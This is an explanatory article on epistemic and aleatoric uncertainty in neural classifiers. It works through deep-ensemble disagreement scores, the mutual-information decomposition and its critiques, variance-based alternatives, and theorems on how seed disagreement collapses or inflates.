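# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in neural classifiers: what ensemble disagreement measures, and how well it detects unfamiliar inputs

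## Two kinds of uncertainty and how an ensemble is used to separate them

A neural classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives a probability for each of a fixed list of classes. It can spread those probabilities over several classes for two different reasons. Sometimes the input is ambiguous. A handwritten stroke could be a 1 or a 7, for example, and more training would not settle which digit the writer meant. Researchers call this ambiguity in the label *aleatoric* uncertainty. The classifier may also have seen too few similar inputs in training to learn the right probabilities, and this gap in what it has learned is called *epistemic* uncertainty.

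Suppose that every input has true label probabilities, which are the frequencies with which the labels would occur if one could repeatedly draw a label for that same input. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the label that would remain even for someone who knew those probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what the probabilities are. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the example of a model that predicts coin flips. However many flips it is trained on, its best prediction remains one half for heads and one half for tails. With a bent coin that nobody has yet tossed, there is also epistemic uncertainty. One half each may still be a sensible first guess, but a hundred tosses would improve on it.

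The distinction matters because the two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. Jain and Bates (2025) point out in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that high epistemic uncertainty in a region of inputs suggests that more training data from that region would improve the model. If the uncertainty is aleatoric, more data of the same kind will not help, and only richer measurements of each case might. We cannot distinguish the two from a single network's output, which can be (0.5, 0.5) for both the fair coin and the bent one. The usual solution is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ.

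### Softmax, entropy and the training loss

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number zₖ for each class k. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With outputs of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes, the probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Entropy then measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread:

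H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, when all classes are equally likely. The three-class prediction above has an entropy of 0.83 nats, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10.

Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average loss over the training examples. The standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. Suppose that pathologists label a certain kind of slide malignant 70% of the time and benign 30% of the time. A network that outputs (0.7, 0.3) for such slides has an average loss of 0.61 on them. A network that outputs (0.99, 0.01) has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is very high on the 30% labeled benign. No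 output has a lower average loss than the true frequencies, and a loss with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. A single network can therefore learn aleatoric uncertainty, at least where training examples are plentiful.

The average loss does not constrain a network's predictions where training examples are missing. Two networks can fit the training set equally well and still give different predictions for an input unlike anything in it. Which network a training run produces depends partly on the random seed, the number that initializes the random-number generator. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. Because the loss has many local minima, runs with different seeds usually end with different weights.

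### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, made a method out of this variation. They take one architecture, train M copies of it independently on the same data from different random initial weights and with different shuffling, and average the resulting probabilities:

p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ

Here pₘ is the prediction of member m, one of the M networks, and p̄ is the prediction of the ensemble. The original recipe uses five members by default and includes an optional step, adversarial training, which adds slightly perturbed copies of the training examples to smooth the predictions. In the original experiments, this step helped on some datasets but was not strictly necessary.

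Bagging, an older way to build an ensemble, trains each member on a random resample of the data, drawn with replacement, so each member sees about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made performance worse, so they gave every member the whole training set. The members of a deep ensemble can therefore differ only because of the random seed, and the procedure doesn't show how the predictions would change if the training data had been different.

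Deep ensembles improve predictions. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reduced the error rate from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but ten networks reduced it only to 18.7%. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty estimates. They add that the apparent advantage narrows once the individual members are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. An ensemble of five networks also takes five times as much computing as a single network.

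### Splitting the entropy in two

Averaging the members gives a better prediction, but it also throws away the differences between them. The standard decomposition recovers those differences. It starts from total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction, and subtracts the average entropy of the members:

disagreement score = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Total uncertainty therefore equals average member entropy plus the disagreement score. In the standard interpretation, average member entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement score estimates epistemic uncertainty. The table shows three two-class cases, with entropies in nats.

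| Members' predictions | Averaged prediction | Total uncertainty | Average member entropy | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half (0.99, 0.01), half (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Half (0.5, 0.5), half (0.99, 0.01) | (0.745, 0.255) | 0.568 | 0.375 | 0.193 |

The top two rows have the same averaged prediction, so the average alone can't distinguish them. When every member gives (0.5, 0.5), the members agree that the two classes are equally likely, and all of the entropy counts as aleatoric. When half the members give nearly all the probability to one class and half give it to the other, almost all of the entropy comes from their disagreement. The bottom row is a mixture, in which the members differ on whether the label is ambiguous at all. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty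 together, describes this as epistemic uncertainty about whether the aleatoric uncertainty is large or small.

The disagreement score always lies between zero and the total uncertainty. It cannot be negative because the averaged prediction has at least as much entropy as the members have on average, and it cannot exceed total uncertainty because the members' entropies are never negative. Smith and Gal point out that the score must therefore be low wherever the averaged prediction has low entropy. If all the members give the same confident answer to a strange input, the score will be near zero even if that answer is wrong.

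Lakshminarayanan and colleagues met a case of this kind. They trained an ensemble on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested it on NotMNIST, a set of images of letters. Agreement among the members was highest for the letter I, which looks like a 1. (They measured disagreement as the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, from each member's prediction to the average. A little algebra shows that this sum is exactly M times the disagreement score.)

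### Where the formula comes from

The decomposition comes from Bayesian statistics and predates deep ensembles. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible network weights, and uses the training data to update it to a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. Predictions are then averaged over the posterior. If the data leave many sets of weights plausible, predictions vary widely between sets drawn from the posterior. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows, and in the limit of infinite data the epistemic uncertainty vanishes.

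Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, arrived at the disagreement score while working on a practical problem: which unlabelled example should one pay to have labelled next? Their answer was the example whose label would, on average, most reduce the entropy of the posterior over the parameters θ. Computed directly, this is hard. The parameter space is usually large, and one would need to update the posterior for every candidate input and every label it might receive. But the expected reduction is the mutual information between the label y and the parameters, which is the amount that learning either one tells about the other. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can compute it from the label's side instead:

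I(y; θ | x, D) = H(y | x, D) − E[H(y | x, θ)]

Here x is the input, D is the training data, and the expectation E is over parameters drawn from the posterior. Both terms are now entropies of a label, which take little computation. Houlsby and colleagues interpret the formula as a search for the input on which plausible parameter settings give confident predictions that disagree the most, and they named their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement.

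Measures that had been used to choose examples were later matched to kinds of uncertainty. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) used the expected entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty, in Bayesian networks that predict a continuous quantity. One toy problem had 750 training points drawn from three clusters, with noise that varied across the input space. Epistemic uncertainty rose in the sparse gaps between the clusters, while total uncertainty did not identify those gaps. This result depended on a good approximation to the posterior. One setting of the approximation gave a decomposition similar to that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that serves as the gold standard, but two other settings did not.

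Smith and Gal applied the same measure to image classifiers, approximating posterior draws by randomly switching off units of a trained network. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) traces the underlying identity to classical information theory and describes it as widely applied in machine learning. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), however, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues question whether mutual information is an appropriate measure of epistemic uncertainty.

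The formula calls for draws from the posterior, but nobody can compute the exact posterior for a modern network, and Jain and Bates note that approximations to it often scale poorly or reduce accuracy. Practitioners therefore use the members of a deep ensemble as the draws in the same formula. The members differ because training started from different points and stopped in different places, and no step in the procedure checks that their spread resembles the spread of weights that the data leave plausible. The disagreement score therefore estimates mutual information only to the extent that networks trained from different seeds are a fair substitute for posterior draws.

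### Two uses for an uncertainty score

Whether the substitute is good enough depends on its use. Most of the literature concerns two tasks. In both, one computes a score for each input and acts when the score is too high.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to flag inputs from a source other than the one that produced the training data, such as letters given to a classifier of digits. There is a clear argument for using disagreement instead of total uncertainty for this task. An image halfway between a 1 and a 7 has high total uncertainty, but as Smith and Gal observe, it is an ordinary member of a set of handwritten digits. A detector based on total uncertainty would wrongly flag this image, while one based on disagreement would not if the ensemble members agree that it is ambiguous. The original experiments on deep ensembles do not test this argument, because Lakshminarayanan and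 colleagues looked at total uncertainty when they showed that larger ensembles gave less confident predictions on unseen classes.

Two numbers usually summarise how well a detector works. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution input. Suppose five in-distribution inputs score 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, and four OOD inputs score 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.08. The OOD input at 0.60 scores higher than all five in-distribution inputs, those at 0.45 and 0.30 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.08 scores higher than two. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 15 of the 20 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 75%. A score unrelated to the source of the input would give 50%, and a perfect one 100%.

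AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. FPR at 95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positive class. Suppose OOD is the positive class. With four OOD inputs, catching 95% of them means catching all four, so the threshold must drop to 0.08. Three of the five in-distribution inputs score at least that much, so the false-positive rate is 60%. If in-distribution is the positive class instead, the detector must accept all five in-distribution inputs, including the one that scores 0.50. It then also accepts three of the four OOD inputs, so the false-positive rate is 75%. Lower is better under both conventions, and a score that cannot distinguish the classes gets about 95%. Because the same nine inputs give two different figures, an FPR at 95 means little unless the reader knows which class is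 positive, whereas AUROC is the same under both conventions.

In selective prediction, the classifier may decline the inputs with the highest scores, perhaps passing them to a human expert, and is judged by its accuracy on the rest. Suppose that, of the five in-distribution inputs above, it misclassifies the ones with scores of 0.50 and 0.10 and gets the ones at 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02 right. Its accuracy on all five is 60%. Declining the input at 0.50 raises that to 75%. Also declining the one at 0.20 lowers it to 67%, because that answer was correct, and declining the one at 0.10 as well raises it to 100% on the remaining two. The risk–coverage curve shows this trade-off by plotting the error rate on the inputs kept against the share kept.

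A score that works well for selective prediction may not work well for OOD detection, or vice versa. A classifier will often be wrong about an image halfway between a 1 and a 7, even if it has learned everything there is to learn about such images, so there is good reason to decline the image in selective prediction but accept it in OOD detection. If the usual interpretation of the disagreement score is right, the score should work best for detecting unfamiliar inputs and should not be expected to catch errors that come from ambiguity alone.

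Researchers dispute whether ensemble disagreement tracks the gaps in what a model has learned or only the randomness of its training. Jain and Bates argue that seed disagreement captures the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from randomness in training. This part is the larger one in their experiments, which they take to explain why deep ensembles work. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also trace the disagreement to randomness in training but consider this a defect. They think it mainly reflects how sensitive the optimisation is to its starting point, and they look for more substantive sources of disagreement, which they express through credal sets, or sets of plausible predictions.

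## What "epistemic" means, and whether mutual information measures it

Researchers define epistemic uncertainty in two ways and usually assume that the definitions agree. One definition is the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, describe it as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, likewise divide total uncertainty into a reducible epistemic part and an irreducible aleatoric part.

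The other definition is the mutual information between the label and the unknown model, the quantity the disagreement score is meant to estimate. It is the average amount by which the entropy of the label would fall if someone revealed the true model. This definition doesn't mention data, so uncertainty can count as epistemic even if no amount of further training would reveal the model. In that case, the two definitions give different results.

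### What counts as reducible

Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that what counts as "reducible" depends on what one holds fixed. For example, two classes may overlap when one measures a single feature, so inputs in the overlap have ambiguous labels. Adding a second feature may separate the classes completely. This removes the ambiguity, but the classifier then needs more data to learn a boundary in two dimensions, so some aleatoric uncertainty has become epistemic. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, also note that reducibility depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge. They compare the question to the dispute between frequentists, who treat probability as a stable frequency, and Bayesians, who treat it as a degree of belief.

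Even with the features fixed, the effect of additional data depends on where they come from. Kendall and Gal trained networks on a quarter, a half and all of CamVid, a set of street scenes, and estimated epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much the outputs varied when they randomly switched off units. On other street scenes, the estimate fell from 1.96 to 1.66 and then 1.36 (in thousandths) as the training set grew. On indoor scenes it was far higher, and it rose slightly, from 10.9 with the smallest training set to 11.8 with the largest. In a separate depth-estimation task, however, the estimate for unfamiliar scenes fell from 15.0 to 4.87. Kendall and Gal nevertheless concluded that enough training data can explain away epistemic uncertainty, "but not for out-of-distribution data". That is a large exception, since epistemic scores are supposed to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

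### Young's two-region example

In a June preprint, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves with a very small example that the two definitions can contradict each other. Every input X is either 0 or 1. A single fair coin toss permanently sets a hidden bit J. At X = 0, each label is a fresh coin toss, independent of J. At X = 1, the label equals J. All training inputs have X = 0, and the task is to predict the label at X = 1.

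A learner who knows these rules but not J gives each label a probability of one half, so total uncertainty is log 2, or 0.693 nats. Anyone who knew J would also know the label, so the average entropy given J is zero and the mutual information is also 0.693 nats. Training examples can't lower it because they are coin tosses whether J is 0 or 1. Even after a million of them, the probability of J = 1 is still one half. Observing a single label at X = 1 reveals J and brings the mutual information to zero.

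Under the mutual-information definition, then, all of this uncertainty is epistemic, because nothing is left uncertain once J is known and the aleatoric part is zero. But if "more data" means more training data, the uncertainty would have to be aleatoric under the reducibility definition, so no classification satisfies both definitions.

Young also works out less extreme versions of this example. In one, the label at X = 1 matches J only 90% of the time, so the mutual information is 0.368 nats and the other 0.325 nats are aleatoric. Training data at X = 0 still have no effect, while ten labels at X = 1 reduce the mutual information to at most 0.006 nats. In another, a small share of the training inputs have X = 1, whereas the original example had none. The mutual information then does go to zero eventually, so the strict contradiction disappears, but this can take a very long time. If one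 training input in 10,000 has X = 1, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the 0.368 nats remains after 5,000 examples. A finite training set can therefore have nearly the same problem even when it is drawn from a distribution that includes X = 1.

### A three-way split

Young's solution is to specify which data one could collect. An *acquisition class* is a set of permitted ways to gather more observations. For each class, one can ask how low the expected mutual information could go with the best plan and an unlimited budget. Write EU for the current mutual information, EU(same) for the lowest value achievable with more draws from the training distribution, and EU(wider) for the lowest value achievable when other sources are also permitted. Then:

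total uncertainty = aleatoric + [EU − EU(same)] + [EU(same) − EU(wider)] + EU(wider)

More of the same data removes the part in the first bracket, which Young calls *sample-reducible*. Removing the second, which Young calls *mechanism-reducible*, requires data from elsewhere. The last term is zero if the wider class includes observations that reveal the hidden variable. The table applies the split to four cases, each with a total uncertainty of 0.693 nats.

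| Case | Aleatoric | Removable by more of the same data | Removable only by different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin known to be fair | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| A bent coin with every bias equally plausible, which one can keep tossing | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0 |
| Young's example with 10% noise | 0.325 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Young's example without noise | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

For the bent coin, let θ be the probability of heads and h(θ) the entropy of a toss. The average of h(θ) over all values of θ from 0 to 1 is 1/2, so the mutual information is log 2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.193.

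More data can even increase mutual information. If D is the data so far and Y the label to be predicted, Young shows that an extra observation Z reduces the mutual information by an average of

I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y, D)

The first term is how much we learn about J from Z, and the second is how much we would still learn about J from Z if we already knew Y. When training examples carry no information about J, the first term is zero, so the reduction is zero or negative. Young demonstrates an increase with two candidate random functions that behave identically where the training inputs lie but vary by different amounts elsewhere. The average mutual information at a point outside the training range rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 examples to 0.0145 with 32. The examples gave no evidence about which candidate was right, but they made each candidate's prediction more specific, so finding out which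 was right became more informative. The increase is small here, but the reducibility definition would lead one to expect a decrease.

### "Reducible in principle"

Few researchers would defend the reducibility definition in the literal form that Young refutes. They could naturally reply that epistemic uncertainty is reducible in principle by some data, and that the two-region example needs a label at X = 1. Young answers that this reply gives up the original definition. If any observation is allowed, "reducible" just means whatever mutual information measures. Otherwise, one has to say which observations are allowed, and the result is the three-way split.

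Young also argues that the literal definition persists in practice even if nobody defends it. Researchers validate estimators by showing that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, and at least one widely used estimator has this decline built into its formula. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source.

This argument works well against the validation tests. In the two-region example, a correct estimator would give 0.693 nats for every size of training set, so a test that requires the estimate to fall as the training set grows would reject it. The argument is weaker against active learning, in which the learner chooses the examples to be labelled. The method of Houlsby and colleagues requests a label for the input with the highest mutual information. In Young's example, that input has X = 1, and its label reveals J. The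 method would fail only if the pool of unlabelled candidates contained no such input. Jain and Bates's advice also withstands the argument, because they recommend more data specifically from the region where uncertainty is high.

### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Young's argument leaves open whether mutual information is a good measure in its own right. Wimmer and colleagues address this question by listing properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty ought to have. Some are uncontroversial. The measure should never be negative, for example, and it should be zero when the learner knows the true label probabilities exactly. Two others cause trouble for mutual information:

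- Epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner considers all possible label probabilities equally plausible.
- It should not change if the learner's beliefs about those probabilities shift to a different average but are just as spread out as before.

Two classes are enough to show the problem with the first of these. Let θ be the true probability of the positive class. If every θ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, as with the bent coin, the mutual information is 0.193 nats. If only θ = 0 and θ = 1 are plausible, each with probability one half, the label is certain given θ, so the mutual information is 0.693 nats, the highest possible value for two classes. Wimmer and colleagues think the second case should have the lower epistemic uncertainty, because a learner who has narrowed θ down to those two values has learned something substantial, that the label isn't random.

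Comparing what the learner knows after one label supports their intuition. If only 0 and 1 are plausible, the label reveals θ. If every value from 0 to 1 is plausible, a positive label only raises the average estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, and the learner still knows little about θ. Mutual information does seem to rank the two states incorrectly if it is meant to measure how far the learner is from knowing θ.

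But mutual information measures how much of the uncertainty about the *label* comes from not knowing θ. If every value of θ is plausible, learning θ would still leave an average of 0.5 nats of uncertainty about the label, so only 0.193 nats can be due to ignorance of θ. On this reading, 0.193 nats is correct. Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics and conclude that mutual information measures divergence or conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. This also describes well what the formula measures in an ensemble, where the hypotheses are the members.

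It is also debatable whether a uniform distribution represents ignorance at all. Suppose a mint makes bent coins with every bias equally often. Someone who knows this knows exactly how θ is distributed, yet has the same uniform distribution as someone who knows nothing. Hüllermeier and Waegeman regard this as a general weakness of using probabilities to represent a lack of knowledge, and it is one motivation for using sets of distributions instead. In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the requirement of a maximum at the uniform distribution is "not without controversy".

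The disagreement score can also change when all members' predictions shift by the same amount. If half the members of an ensemble give the positive class a probability of 0.4 and half give it 0.6, the score is 0.020 nats. If both groups move up by 0.4, to 0.8 and 1.0, the score rises to 0.075, although the groups are no further apart. Whether this is a defect depends on how one values errors. Under cross-entropy, a prediction of 1.0 incurs infinite loss if the label is negative, so the difference between 0.8 and 1.0 matters more than the difference between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone who cares about differences in probability as such would want the two scores to be equal.

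Wimmer and colleagues also claim that mutual information can fail to increase when beliefs about θ spread out around the same average. This appears to be a mistake. Entropy is concave, so spreading the beliefs out lowers the average entropy given θ, while total uncertainty depends only on the average prediction and stays the same. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it has to increase. Their example compares beliefs that average 0.7 with beliefs that average 0.5, so it does not test the claim. Sale and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the earlier paper, later listed this increase among the properties that a label-by-label version of the entropy measure satisfies. With two classes, the epistemic term of that version is exactly twice the mutual information.

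Another criticism is of treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Before any training, one might want both total and epistemic uncertainty to be at their maximum. If the two have the same maximum, the aleatoric part must be zero, even if the labels are random. The standard formula avoids this by giving the bent coin an aleatoric term of 0.5 before any tosses, but that number is only an average over the learner's beliefs. The coin might have two heads, in which case its true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. The aleatoric term is therefore an estimate that depends on what the learner doesn't know, not a measurement of noise in the data.

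### Values that a small ensemble cannot produce

The arguments so far concern a learner with a full distribution over θ, but an ensemble has only a few members. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes some pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values impossible, whatever the members predict.

If an ensemble has five members and two classes, and every member is completely certain, the aleatoric term is zero and the members can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. The disagreement score must then be 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats. A score between these values, such as 0.2, requires at least one member to be unsure, which makes the aleatoric term greater than zero.

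For two classes, Christensen and colleagues prove which predictions give the lowest aleatoric term for a given total uncertainty: all but at most one of the members must be certain. If two members are unsure, one can shift a little probability between them in opposite directions, which keeps the averaged prediction the same but lowers their average entropy. Near full confidence, the best case has M − 1 members certain of the same class, while the remaining one gives probability s to the other class. The two quantities are then:

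aleatoric term = h(s) / M

total uncertainty = h(s / M)

Since h(s) is at most log 2, the gap in the possible values extends only to an aleatoric term of log 2 / M, or 0.139 nats with five members. For more than two classes, the exact boundary of the gap is a conjecture that agrees with their simulations.

These formulas also show why the aleatoric term must exceed the epistemic one when confidence is high. When s is small, the aleatoric term is approximately (s/M)(1 + log(1/s)) and the epistemic term is approximately (s/M) log M. As s shrinks, log(1/s) grows while log M stays fixed. With five members and two classes, the aleatoric term must be larger whenever the averaged prediction gives at least 93% to one class. With ten members, the threshold is about 98%.

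Suppose, for example, that four members give a class 100% and the fifth gives it 80%. The aleatoric term is 0.100 nats and the epistemic term is 0.068. Although the aleatoric term is larger, the input may not be mostly ambiguous, because four of the five predictions show no ambiguity and the fifth may differ only because of its random seed. More members would relax the constraint.

Christensen and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of *epistemic collapse*, the tendency of the epistemic term to shrink as networks get larger. Larger networks usually make more confident predictions, and the constraint applies to those. In their experiments on small images, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest networks and rose when they added ensemble members. Small ensembles also underestimate mutual information on average, even when the members are independent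 draws from a fixed distribution.

The result undermines using the split for a single confident prediction to diagnose why the model is unsure. It does not show that the disagreement score is useless for OOD detection, because a detector compares scores across inputs and never compares an input's epistemic term with its aleatoric term.

### Variance instead of entropy

Sale and colleagues propose a decomposition that removes the dependence on location. They treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and use variance instead of entropy. Let Yₖ be 1 if the label is class k and 0 otherwise, and let θₖ be the unknown true probability of that class. The law of total variance gives:

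Var(Yₖ) = E[θₖ(1 − θₖ)] + Var(θₖ)

The left side is the total uncertainty about class k. On the right, E[θₖ(1 − θₖ)] is the aleatoric part and Var(θₖ) the epistemic part. Adding up the classes gives overall values. For an ensemble, the epistemic part is the average squared distance of the members from their mean:

epistemic variance = Σₖ (1/M) Σₘ (pₘₖ − p̄ₖ)²

Here pₘₖ is the probability that member m gives to class k, and p̄ₖ is the average over the members. As in the entropy-based decomposition, total uncertainty is the lowest expected loss achievable without knowing the true probabilities, aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that remains after learning them, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. Using cross-entropy as the loss gives entropies, while using squared error gives variances.

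The ensembles with predictions of 0.4 and 0.6, and of 0.8 and 1.0, now have the same epistemic uncertainty, 0.02. But the bent coin gets 1/6, and the state in which only θ = 0 and θ = 1 are plausible gets 1/2, so variance ranks these two states in the same order as mutual information does. Consistent with this, Sale and colleagues' theorem lists the maximum at the uniform distribution as a property of total variance only. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) claims more than the theorem supports when it says that the variance decomposition avoids the violations found for mutual information.

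Another advantage is that one can see which classes are responsible for the uncertainty. Sale and colleagues give the example of a cancer patient's scan on which both kinds of uncertainty were low for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could then ask experts to label more cases of those two diseases instead of every disease. However, this is a single illustrative image, and they did not test whether the extra labels would have helped.

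### From definitions to trained networks

Proofs of this kind can establish that a measure conflicts with a definition or lacks a desired property, but not what a network will predict after training, which often matters more than the choice of formula. Sale and colleagues compared mutual information and variance as OOD detectors and found that they performed almost equally well on the same predictions, despite their different axiomatic properties. For ensembles of five networks trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with handwritten digits as the OOD inputs, AUROC was 89.5% for mutual information and 88.2% for variance. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with house numbers as the OOD inputs, the figures were 76.0% and 76.1%.

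Changing the learner while keeping the formula can make a bigger difference. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them irregular polygons. They computed mutual information for deep ensembles and for a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian distribution around the weights of one trained network. With the Laplace approximation, almost all of the extra uncertainty about the polygons was epistemic. With the ensembles, the aleatoric term rose as well, although the polygons belonged to neither class. In another experiment, they shrank images of digits to 3 × 3 pixels. The ensembles' accuracy collapsed, but their epistemic term stayed low and nearly constant. The axioms don't predict these differences. Explaining them requires assumptions about how training produces the members' predictions, which Young adds in separate theorems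 about ensembles.

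## What proofs say about disagreement between random seeds

Young proves two theorems about ensembles. In the *collapse* theorem, the training objective has a single best predictor, and every member converges to it. In the *inflation* theorem, infinitely many predictors fit the training data perfectly, and the random seed determines which one each member learns. In both cases, the disagreement among members depends on the training procedure, and the formula for it does not include the mutual information.

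### Collapse: every member finds the same predictor

The collapse theorem concerns networks trained on a stream of small problems instead of one dataset. For each problem, the network receives that problem's data as input and must predict a new label. Prior-fitted networks are trained this way, on large numbers of synthetic datasets.

Suppose that every problem is a fresh copy of the two-region example with 10% noise, where the data carry no information about the hidden bit J that governs the label. The argument then has five steps:

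1. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so one predictor has the lowest average loss over all problems. Here it gives each label a probability of one half.
2. Young assumes that the network can represent this predictor and that, with enough training, every seed brings the network arbitrarily close to it.
3. The seeds are independent, so all the members approach the same predictor together.
4. The disagreement score is continuous and equals zero when the members are identical, so it goes to zero.
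5. The mutual information is a property of the problem, so training leaves it at 0.368 nats.

In an ensemble that gave the right answer, half the members would act as if J were 1 and predict a positive label with probability 0.9, while the other half would predict 0.1. Their disagreement score would be 0.368 nats. But each member would have an average loss of 1.20, compared with 0.69 for a member that always predicts one half, so training removes the differences that the disagreement score depends on.

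Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks. Each network had one hidden layer of 32 units and was trained on 12 random bits. Averaged over ten independent ensembles, the disagreement score was 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value remained 0.3681. The early score is no better founded than the late one, since it reflects the networks' random starting weights.

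It is less clear how much this matters for an ordinary deep ensemble. Its members are all trained on one fixed dataset, on which many different predictors can share the lowest loss, which violates the theorem's main assumption. Young's experiment doesn't settle the question, because its networks were trained on new problems in every batch. Members of an ordinary ensemble tend to agree where training examples are dense, but epistemic uncertainty is usually low there too. The theorem is a strong objection to using seed disagreement with prior-fitted networks, but a much weaker one to using it with image classifiers.

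### Inflation: the starting weights survive training

Young regards the inflation theorem as closer to a deep ensemble trained once on one dataset. The theorem concerns a linear model, which predicts a number by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding the results. The model has more weights than there are training examples, and the labels contain no noise. Each ensemble member starts from weights drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation α, then minimises the squared error by gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps.

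The gradient of the squared error is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. Training can therefore change the weights only in directions that one can build by scaling and adding training inputs, which together form the *span* of those inputs. The rest of the starting weights stay as they were. The members end up agreeing on everything within the span, and the variance of their predictions for a query x is:

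ensemble variance = α² ‖x⊥‖²

Here x⊥ is the part of x at right angles to every training input, and ‖x⊥‖² is its squared length.

For example, suppose that the only training input is (1, 0), with label y, and that a member starts with weights (a, b). Its prediction for the training input is a, so training moves a to y and does not change b. Its prediction for the query (0, 1) is b, which is random and independent of the data. The variance of this prediction across members is 0.01 if α is 0.1 and 1 if α is 1.

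The correct variance depends on what one believed about the weights before training. If one knew the true weights, there would be no epistemic uncertainty, and any disagreement would be spurious. If the true weights come from a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the exact posterior variance is τ² ‖x⊥‖². The table compares this with the ensemble's variance for four queries when τ is 1.

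| Query | Ensemble variance, α = 0.1 | Ensemble variance, α = 1 | Exact posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 0.04 | 4 | 4 |

The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct variance, so it is right only if the starting weights have the same scale as the prior. When τ is 1, the ensemble understates the variance a hundredfold at α = 0.1 and overstates it a hundredfold at α = 10. To check the formula numerically, Young trained ensembles of 256 linear models with 60 weights on 20 examples, for 11 values of α between about 0.03 and 10. The formula's median error was 1.9%.

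This result also depends on training without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many people use. In the linear model, even a small penalty pulls b toward zero for every member. The objective then has a single minimum, so the disagreement disappears with enough training, and the model moves from inflation to collapse. Stopping early would preserve part of the disagreement. Young therefore describes practical ensembles as lying between the two cases.

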